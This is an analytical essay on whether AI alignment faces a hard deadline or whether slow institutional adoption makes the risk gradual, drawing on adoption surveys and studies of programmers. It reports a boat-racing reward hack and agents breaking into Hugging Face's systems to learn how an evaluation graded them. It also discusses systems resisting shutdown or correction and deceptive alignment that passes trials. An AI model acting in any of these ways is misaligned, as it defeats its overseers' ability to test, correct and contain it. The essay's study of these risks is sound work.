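# Gradual AI adoption and the idea of a deadline for alignment

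## The deadline argument and the objection from gradual change

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it could do otherwise. This is difficult because developers don't write a modern AI model's rules line by line. They set up a training process that rewards some behaviour, then find out how the resulting model behaves. One program trained on a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets, so it circled the same few targets and never finished the race. It did this without anyone asking it to or misusing it. With more capable systems, the worry is mostly about new situations. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment, since a system can behave well in the situations its training covered and badly in others. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, describes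 an incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face in which OpenAI's agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of their training.

Many people who work on alignment describe it as a race to solve the problem before AI reaches some dangerous level of capability (roughly, the range of tasks a system can carry out correctly), after which it will be too late. Critics reply that AI gains influence slowly, as firms and public bodies adopt it, so no single date decides the outcome. Each position depends on an assumption about where the danger comes from.

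### The premises

The deadline argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. At some level of capability, a misaligned AI system does damage that nobody can undo.
2. AI will reach that level at some date. Call it T.
3. Alignment work protects people only if researchers finish it, and developers build it into their systems, by T.
4. So alignment research has to outrun capability.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades, gives a stark recent version of the argument in *The Problem* (2025). The paper supports premise 1 by arguing that a system good at long projects is useful because it keeps pursuing its target when something gets in the way. Developers who try to correct the system are also in the way, since it is more likely to reach almost any target if nobody shuts it down or gives it a different one. Developers can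 retrain a weak system that has the wrong target, but a system far more capable than they are may be able to stop them. On this account, whether a mistake can be corrected depends on how capable the system is, which is why the premise refers to a level of capability.

On premise 2, MIRI's researchers wrote that they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. They also doubt that AI will stay near human level for long. In about a year, programs playing the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that a loop in which AI improves itself would start in 2 to 10 years, a forecast the group has since shortened. The start of this loop need not be T, since an AI system could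 speed up AI research without being able to do anything irreversible.

Premise 3 is the least obvious, because engineers usually get things working by letting them fail and fixing them, and the same approach might work for aligning powerful systems after they arrive. MIRI answers that many of the relevant problems do not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so developers would first meet them on what it calls the "first critical try", when a failure would be catastrophic and impossible to correct.

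If the remaining alignment research takes six years and T is four years off, then either the research has to go faster or capability progress has to go slower, and the premises don't determine which. Pachocki wants both. He warns that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence, and he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* likewise treats it as an open decision whether the whole field should slow down as it nears recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

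### The objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that outperforms people at a wide variety of tasks. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear finish line, because an explosion is unmistakable and the bomb changed world politics at once. They argue that no particular level of AI capability has special significance, so nobody can observe the moment of reaching AGI, and little changes immediately afterwards.

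Their argument about risk rests on separating capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Their example is the description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Some of what he describes, such as proving unsolved theorems, depends on the system itself. Other parts, such as directing experiments and ordering materials, depend on what people let the system do. It can order materials only if somebody has given it an account and a budget.

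The objection is strongest when we look at this handover of power step by step. A hospital lets an AI system draft letters. If the letters are good, it may let the system sort scans, and years later perhaps adjust doses under supervision. A bank and a tax office do the same at their own pace. Each new permission adds some risk, but the institution can revoke it. The total risk builds up from thousands of such decisions over many years. An alignment method that arrives halfway through still protects every system installed afterwards. Institutions can also replace some older systems with ones that use the method, so there is no single date after which it would be too late.

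This is an objection to premise 1. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably rise indefinitely, but they deny that rising capability has to turn into uncontrolled power. If they are right, T does not exist, and premise 3, which refers to T, loses its meaning. A more modest critic, who might think the risk is very high, could dispute only premise 3, on the ground that late alignment work still does some good.

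An older argument from slowness made a much weaker claim. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* recounts how the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, sorted scenarios by the time between human-level AI and superintelligent AI. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was reasonably safe because people would have time to coordinate and solve alignment. His argument still assumes a deadline but allows more time to meet it, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan want to do away with the deadline.

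They do make one large exception, for recursive self-improvement (RSI). *AGI is not a milestone* concedes that it might be possible and might bring some discontinuities, and calls for early warning systems. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan predicted that even complete automation of tasks in most cognitive jobs would bring no sudden change, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between the tasks. He regards this human bottleneck as essential for staying in control. But he thinks people could lose control under "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI improves AI without such human involvement. That comes close to accepting a threshold after all, though this one lies in how people organise research, so they can decline to cross it, unlike a capability level that competitors will reach anyway. Still, if a lab planned to close the loop next March, Narayanan's reasoning would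 seem to require adequate means of control by then.

### Hard and soft deadlines

A deadline is hard if work finished after it is worth nothing. A Mars probe, for example, has to leave while the planets are suitably placed, and a rocket that is ready a week after the launch window closes has to wait about two years for another chance. A deadline is soft if late work is worth less the longer it is delayed, but is still worth something. Someone who pays a tax bill four months late owes interest and perhaps a penalty, and would owe more after a year, but paying late is better than never paying.

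Let v(t) be the protection that alignment work provides if researchers finish it at time t, and let V be its full value. With a hard deadline T, v(t) = V up to T and v(t) = 0 afterwards. With a soft deadline, v(t) falls as t grows but does not drop to zero at any particular date. The deadline argument requires a hard deadline, and a harsher one than the rocket team's, because the team can wait for another launch window, whereas an irreversible catastrophe rules out a second attempt. The objection from gradual change is that the deadline is soft.

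Uncertainty makes hard and soft deadlines easy to confuse. Suppose the deadline is hard, but all anyone knows is that T is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten years. Work finished after t years then has an expected value of V × (1 − t/10), so each year of delay reduces the expected value by a tenth of V. To someone planning a research budget, this looks exactly like a soft deadline. A forecast that the expected loss from delay rises smoothly therefore doesn't rule out a hard deadline, because the forecaster may just not know when it falls. The difference matters once the deadline has passed, since more alignment work is then pointless if the deadline was hard but may be more urgent than ever if it was soft.

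### What "gradual" describes

People on both sides call AI progress gradual, but they may mean that AI's capabilities, use, or dangers are growing gradually. Evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

People who speak of a continuous takeoff usually mean that AI capabilities grow without large sudden jumps. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) says the company once expected AGI to arrive in a discontinuous moment, but now regards the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. It concludes that in a continuous world, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing products helps. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects to the word "continuous". Forecasters typically call progress continuous when it matches the trend extrapolated from past data, and that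 trend can be very steep. The same OpenAI page predicts that the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's than today's differs from the world of the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. MIRI replies that being able to predict an extreme change does not make it safer.

MIRI has the better of this exchange, I think most readers would agree, at least about the word.

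A defender of the deadline can accept continuous progress without weakening the argument, and the *AI 2027* team does accept it. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote with the team, the team expects progress to be continuous but to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research.

People disagree about whether that acceleration has begun. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes both sides. The writer Ramez Naam sees no sign of faster progress and expects diminishing returns. The evaluation group METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data, guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration there, perhaps 80%. Smith doubts that the debate should be about a single explosive event.

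*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes adoption, the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, from diffusion, the broader social process through which adoption rises. Diffusion can be slow even when capabilities improve suddenly. Narayanan and Kapoor say that sudden improvements in AI methods are possible but would not translate directly into economic effects. Their objection therefore does not depend on a continuous takeoff, and a sudden jump on a benchmark would not refute it. Their opponents expect powerful AI to speed up diffusion too. Williams (2026) summarises this view in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, saying that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, but superintelligence would transform the world very shortly after arriving.

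Danger need not grow along either curve. As a crude example, suppose that a system can seize something people could not take back only if all fifty steps of a plan succeed, and that each step has the same independent probability of success.

| Reliability per step | Chance that all fifty steps work |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Reliability on each step might rise gradually from 90% to 99% over several generations of models, while the chance of completing the plan rises more than a hundredfold. In practice, a system can retry a failed step and defenders can react, so the arithmetic shows only that smooth growth in capability is compatible with a steep rise in danger. It also leaves out how many people use the system. A million copies in offices may have far more access than one copy in a laboratory, although each copy is equally reliable.

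Alignment can also fail as capability grows. *A central AI alignment problem* uses human evolution as an analogy. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, and for a long time their appetites for food and sex helped do that. Then people became able to reason abstractly and invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. An observer who had seen only the earlier behaviour would have judged the appetites well matched to the goal. If AI training works similarly, good behaviour in weaker systems could be a poor guide to how stronger ones will behave, even when each model is only slightly more capable than the last. The analogy is contestable because developers, unlike natural selection, can inspect and retrain a model at every stage.

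The objection from gradual change therefore depends on danger following diffusion, as well as on diffusion being slow. *AI as Normal Technology* asserts that link, holding that risks arise primarily from deployment rather than development. The deadline argument depends on danger following capability closely enough that one system, or a few, could do irreversible harm however little the rest of society has adopted AI. Someone can accept that AI's economic effects are gradual and still reject the link between danger and diffusion, as does a critic discussed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). He finds the economic record so far consistent with a normal general-purpose technology, but he points to cyberattacks and biological threats, expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many new domains, and wants governments to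 restrict what companies can release.

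## How quickly AI spreads through institutions

The claim that AI spreads slowly is the part of the objection from gradual change that can be tested with data. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI's transformative effects would take decades to arrive. Since then, surveys of adults and businesses and two large studies of programmers have measured how far AI has spread, but they don't all measure the same thing. Someone who says that AI is spreading fast may mean that millions of people have access to a chatbot, that they rely on it for much of the working day, or that organisations have restructured their work around it.

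### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute divides the path from a laboratory result to an economic effect into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor that writes part of the program. In adoption, people and firms start using the product. In diffusion, more of them use it, and workplaces, laws and habits change around it. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure. Benchmarks measure methods, so a high benchmark score is evidence only about invention. Trials with professionals measure products, surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics measure the adaptation that follows.

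At the invention stage, progress is limited mostly by herding. AI researchers crowd around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades before these came to dominate the field. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely much on this limit, since their argument doesn't require methods to improve slowly.

Innovation is slow because a product has to work reliably, and a capable model often doesn't. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but practising lawyers mostly do work that can't be marked against an answer key. The essay also compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions, and the driving yields better data for improving the software. That loop took more than two decades because developers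 could not safely make each round of driving much larger than the last. Organisations also rely on a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each sector and sometimes in each firm.

Adoption depends on people's habits. A company can release a product worldwide in a day, but users still have to learn what it is good for, what it gets wrong, and which parts of their routine to change.

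Narayanan and Kapoor compare the diffusion of AI to the electrification of factories, as described by the economic historian Paul David. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. A steam-powered factory had one big engine turning a long shaft, with belts running from the shaft to each machine. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor and left everything else alone gained little. The gains came when owners redesigned the whole building around the production line. They also had to give workers more autonomy, hire and train differently, and work out new methods of process control by trial and error. Because better motors alone would not have sped up this process much, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better models will do much to speed up the diffusion of AI.

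### Why safety-critical uses lag

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence on high-stakes uses comes from an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, for which they listed about 50 applications. In each, an organisation uses machine learning to predict what a particular person will do, then makes a decision about that person. It might predict how likely a defendant is to reoffend, a customer is to make an insurance claim, or a parent is to mistreat a child. Most of the organisations use regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked variables. They rarely use more complex methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor found none using transformers, the design behind today's language models.

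The essay gives safety as a major reason for slow adoption. Its example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One variable it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting sepsis that a doctor had already spotted. That clue was missing in hospitals, where the tool has to predict sepsis before a doctor treats it. Somebody would probably have noticed the problem in a model with a handful of variables, but it is easy to overlook among hundreds. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration slow adoption further by requiring evidence before a medical device can be sold.

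Driverless cars got through these barriers in some cities. The essay attributes the success of Waymo, the leading operator, partly to caution. Its rival Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes and lost its licence, which was a big part of why it fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused commercial success, although they compare only four companies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, complain that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. If they are right, adoption can stay slow after the safety reason for delay has gone. That supports the forecast of slow diffusion, but it also suggests that institutions don't always hold back for good reasons.

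### The adoption curve

Adoption of a new technology typically starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. The usual way to describe this is the logistic curve:

A(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here A(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t (in years), t0 is the time when half of them have adopted, and k sets how steep the curve is. The formula follows from assuming that adoption grows at the rate k × A × (1 − A), so growth requires both existing users, from whom others learn, and people who have yet to start.

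To find how long the main part of the process takes, rearrange the formula as A/(1 − A) = e^(k(t − t0)) and take logarithms:

t = t0 + (1/k) × ln(A/(1 − A))

At 10% adoption, A/(1 − A) is 1/9, and at 90% it is 9. Since ln 9 is about 2.2, adoption passes 10% about 2.2/k years before t0 and 90% about 2.2/k years after it. The rise from 10% to 90% therefore takes about 4.4/k years, which is about 4.4 years if k is 1 and 40 years if k is 0.11.

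The formula treats adoption as yes or no, so a firm where one employee asks a chatbot for help once a week counts the same as a firm that has rebuilt every department around AI. Access, weekly use, daily use and reorganising work around AI would each need a curve with its own k and t0. A steep curve for access doesn't imply a steep one for reorganised work.

### What the surveys measure

AI has spread quickly when measured by access and occasional use. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix, and concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) calls this comparison misleading because social media apps are of little use until other people join, Netflix required a subscription, and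 two months is too short for the hard parts of diffusion to begin.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the chart, but use kept rising long after those two months. A widely reported study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in August 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which collects such surveys, put the figure at 62% in May 2026. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, also finds that AI reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that a personal computer was a large purchase, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, so equal percentages don't reflect equal commitment.

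Nearly 90% of AI users in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's figures use it every week, but only a quarter, or roughly 15% of American adults, use it every day. In the August 2024 study, the 40% who used generative AI did so for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours, which the study translated into a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

Results differ more across business surveys, mainly because they count different firms and different kinds of use. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports an index that the payments company Ramp calculates from what businesses spend on AI services. The index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software. The US Census Bureau surveys a far broader set of businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the national result, and Willison's *The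 U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) breaks it down by firm size. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives for *Firm Data on AI* (2026).

| Businesses counted | What counts as use | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Businesses in Ramp's index, September 2026 | Paying for an AI product or service | More than half |
| US businesses, early October 2026 (Census) | Any use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
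| US businesses with 250 or more employees, October 2026 (Census, average of six surveys) | The same | 40.7% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia (Yotzov and colleagues) | An executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% |

Measured AI adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI "in producing goods or services". When it broadened the question to any business function, the measured rate jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Combining the two series would therefore show a false surge in adoption.

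Within each version of the question, though, the trend is steady. Under the new wording, the national figure rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, which implies a k of about 0.5 a year on a logistic curve. The old question, on which 3.7% of businesses answered yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025, also gives about 0.5. At that rate, adoption would take roughly nine years to go from 10% to 90%, and half of American businesses would be using AI around the end of 2028. This is much faster than electrification, which took decades, although a business can meet the Census Bureau's definition with a single employee using a free account.

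The estimate depends on every business eventually adopting AI. If only half ever do, the same two points give a steeper curve (k of about 0.7) with its midpoint in October 2026, so growth would already be about to slow. These cases are hard to tell apart from early data. Executives expect little further spread. In surveys reported by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a net 4% of firms expect to start using AI over the next three years, and firms in most of the countries forecast a fall in their use of generative AI.

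Surveys show little sign that firms have reorganised work around AI. More than two thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed use AI regularly, but for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. For the next three years, they predicted a 1.4% gain in productivity and a 0.7% cut in jobs. Tabarrok reports similar answers from the Census Bureau's survey of November 2025 to February 2026, in which 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their headcount and the rest divided almost evenly between increases and cuts. According to Stanford HAI, AI's effects on productivity are measurable in narrow tasks, but the evidence for whole economies is early and mixed.

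Factories in 1900 were in a similar position, with many electric motors but little visible benefit from them. But a technology that never matters much would also produce these numbers, so the resemblance to electrification isn't enough to show that AI will have a large effect.

### Programmers

Software is where adoption has gone furthest, and researchers can follow it there in detail because programmers' tools record almost everything they do.

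*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The chief measured output in merged pull requests per engineer (a pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before it is merged). Using records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, the paper compares each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

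The company reached its target in the tenth month. The announcement itself changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept climbing with experience, doubling after roughly nine months of use. Under the researchers' strictest controls for the calendar month, the gain was 1.5-fold. This is quite close to the learning curve that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, except that it took months.

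The gain was large in newer parts of the code and barely present in older ones. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Within months, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, so there was no visible loss of quality. The researchers consider their result an upper bound for the industry, since the company was keen on AI and paid for it without limits. They couldn't assign AI use at random, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

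An increase in pull requests does not necessarily mean that people use more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Pull requests, the measure in the company study, rose by 150%, but the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases, the packaged versions that users can install, by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but people's total use of new apps did not increase.

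Their explanation is that people still do the reviewing, the combining and the launching, and that extra code is a poor substitute for this work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that each input is worth little without more of the other. A simplified version with equal weights shows how severe that is. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage, and let output be

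Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Start with X = H = 1, so that Y = 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An infinite amount of code raises it by just 26%, because human effort hasn't changed.

This is the strongest quantitative support so far for the claim that human bottlenecks slow AI's effects, though it leaves out software that companies write for their own use. The bottleneck could also shift, because H is no longer purely human effort once a firm lets AI review code as well as write it. The company in the other study had begun to do this within a year, so the change didn't require a generation of managers to retire. But that company was unusually willing to adopt AI, and people in its industry can reverse most mistakes, so a hospital might well take far longer.

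### The dispute over speed

The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative users, although the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of 50 applications consists of specialised systems that an institution has to buy, test and install. A hospital's medical director might spend months in meetings before paying for a sepsis predictor, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot can type in the treatment plan. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Because a language model is general and can be consulted much like a junior colleague, people in a profession can start using it without their institution deciding anything.

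The project also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance. An official could ask a chatbot for a tariff schedule in a single session. Several news outlets suspected that something similar happened with the American tariffs of April 2025, but the government denies it. The users who matter most in the project's scenario are the AI labs, politicians and their staff, and the military. In one survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week.

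In the project's view, the limits on how quickly AI spreads depend mainly on data efficiency, or how much a system can learn from a given amount of experience. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. If future AI systems learn as efficiently, the two decades that self-driving cars needed would reflect the inefficiency of older software and would be a poor guide to how long later systems will take.

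That is a fair objection to the essay's example, but a system that learns a skill quickly can still take a long time to prove reliable. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per hundred million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover about three hundred million miles without a fatal crash before its operator could claim, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. Learning from less data doesn't reduce that distance, although less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. How much this slows adoption depends on whether anyone requires such proof, and American regulators haven't required it for driverless cars. According to the essay, they take a light-touch approach in which they set standards, gather evidence and can revoke a company's licence. There is even less oversight when a doctor consults a chatbot in another window.

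Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their September 2025 guide that "deployment is not diffusion". Companies can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was about 12% in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice liability and professional codes discourage doctors from letting AI make the decision itself.

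Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why adoption feels faster than it is. People who came to the internet in the 1990s waited for prices to fall and learned the basics at work or at a friend's house. New AI capabilities are available as soon as people hear of them, so people are constantly deciding whether to use them, even if they mostly decide not to.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The 1% figure didn't last because, by the guide's own account, OpenAI dramatically raised the use of thinking models with GPT-5, which switches to them automatically. That product change removed a barrier that might have been mistaken for human inertia. The two figures for doctors, 76% and 12%, are so far apart that the surveys must have counted different things, and neither measures how often a doctor changed a treatment because of what a chatbot wrote. It is also no longer clear that health care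 lags behind other sectors. According to Kent Applied, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses were using AI by early October 2026, slightly above the national average, though the survey doesn't separate diagnosis from paperwork.

As of late 2026, wide but shallow use of AI has clearly spread fast. It is still unclear whether institutions will change as slowly as factories did, and counting more users won't settle that. Better evidence would be records of which decisions organisations have handed to AI, how closely people still check those decisions, and how easily the organisations could return them to people. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability, though Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, again makes an exception for recursive self-improvement.

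Average adoption rates also don't show how early the most aggressive adopters move. On a logistic curve with growth rate k, adoption reaches 1% of eventual users about 4.6/k years before it reaches half of them, or about nine years if k is 0.5. A few organisations could therefore give AI a great deal of authority long before most others do. How much that matters depends on whether a failure in one of them would spread beyond it.

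## Whether risk depends on the power people give to AI

A failure at one hospital or bank stays small if the AI system there can do only what its employer allows. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this idea to get from slow adoption to slow risk. Their inference has four steps:

1. A system can do harm on a large scale only if it has power, and capability alone doesn't supply that.
2. Systems get their power mainly from the people and institutions that deploy them.
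3. Institutions hand over important decisions only after a system has done well with less important ones.
4. So dangerous amounts of power arrive late, through many decisions that people can reverse.

### Capability and power

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a causal chain in which rising capability leads to more power, and more power leads to a loss of control. They expect capability to keep rising, so preventing a loss of control means breaking one of these two links. Those who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they work on alignment to keep a powerful system from acting against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from getting that power.

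Narayanan and Kapoor use human history as evidence that power can grow without intelligence growing. People today differ little in biology from ancestors who could not have altered the climate, but they have more knowledge and better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as another such tool, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. In their 2025 guide, they add that many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. By October 2026, the distinction between intelligence and power was the title of The Ezra Klein Show's interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). The question in the show's introduction is whether AI is an "alien mind" or close enough to past revolutionary technologies that people already have a road map for it.

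Step 2 is harder to defend, because people often gain power that nobody meant to give them. Con artists talk victims into bank transfers, and burglars pick locks. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also criticise the tests that seem to show otherwise. In one test, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others gave a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted. This is a good criticism of the tests, but it doesn't show how persuasive AI can be. The AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the ceiling at the human level, and gives the example of forecasting, about which Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction. In 1980, anyone looking for the limit of human forecasting skill would have picked professional pundits. Researchers have since found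 individuals who do better, and ways of combining forecasts that do better still.

A system that can hack can gain power without persuading anyone to grant it. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) now treat cyberattacks as an urgent risk because agents can carry them out autonomously, and they admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas like this. They also argue that known methods of control would have prevented the incident, which supports keeping power away from AI systems. But step 2 needs to be amended, because a system may be able to turn a little access into a lot. The power an institution grants is therefore only a lower bound on the power the system has.

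### Trials in minor roles

Narayanan and Kapoor defend step 3 with a reply to the "paperclip maximizer" thought experiment. In it, an AI system is told to make as many paperclips as possible and takes the instruction so literally that it seizes the world's resources, including those people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system this literal-minded would fail long before anyone trusted it with something important. For example, a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips if it took the instruction literally, and its owner would switch it off.

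Trying AI systems in minor roles before giving them real authority screens out bad systems only if they behave badly during the trial. Suppose that one system in ten would do serious harm if it had real authority, and that trials expose 95% of those while passing every good system. The share of bad systems among those that pass is then 0.005/0.905, or about 0.6%. But if the bad systems behave well until the stakes are high, they all pass. The share then stays at 10% however long the trial lasts, even though each year without incident would make managers more confident.

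Researchers call this second case deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, which isn't possible with a human liar, and they can use other AI systems to help. They need a test that a bad system fails even while it is behaving well. Such a test may well be possible, but it would have to come from technical research, much of it alignment research. Slow adoption helps only by leaving more time for that work.

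Institutions also have to hold the trials in the first place. The AI Futures Project points to the social network X, which in July 2025 updated its built-in chatbot, Grok, apparently without testing the update properly. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that posting on a social network is one of the minor roles in which they expect systems to fail. But users seem to have lost very little trust in Grok afterward, which is worrying for their argument.

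### What "speculative" means

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, which include accidents, arms races and misuse. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero, and further observation or research could settle this. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The uncertainty came from their measurements, and better measurements resolved it. But if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, the uncertainty comes mostly from how events will unfold, and more observation won't remove much of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the uncertainty about catastrophic misalignment is like the uncertainty about the asteroid, because the argument for the risk rests on assumptions about AI systems that may turn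 out to be false.

The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction because someone with perfect foresight would also put the chance of nuclear war at either 0% or 100%. Actual forecasters disagree widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The project also argues that a speculative risk isn't necessarily improbable. Its example is from early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated its growth and expected a pandemic, while others thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world usually doesn't change very quickly.

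For a one-off decision, a 10% chance of losing everything is equally bad whether it reflects ignorance or luck. The difference matters when someone is deciding whether to wait. Astronomers could wait because they expected better data years before the possible asteroid impact in 2032. Waiting makes sense for AI only if research can show how systems much more capable than today's will behave before anyone builds them and gives them power, or before they take it.

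Narayanan and Kapoor don't tell governments to ignore misalignment, and the AI Futures Project concedes that it only inferred this recommendation. They refuse to put a probability of AI catastrophe into a cost-benefit calculation, because estimates have no solid basis and often differ by orders of magnitude. The "normal technology" label matters most when strengthening one defence weakens another. For example, releasing powerful models openly might give more people the means to defend themselves but also make a superintelligent system harder to control. In such cases, Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously go ahead while preparing to change course.

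### Defences outside the model

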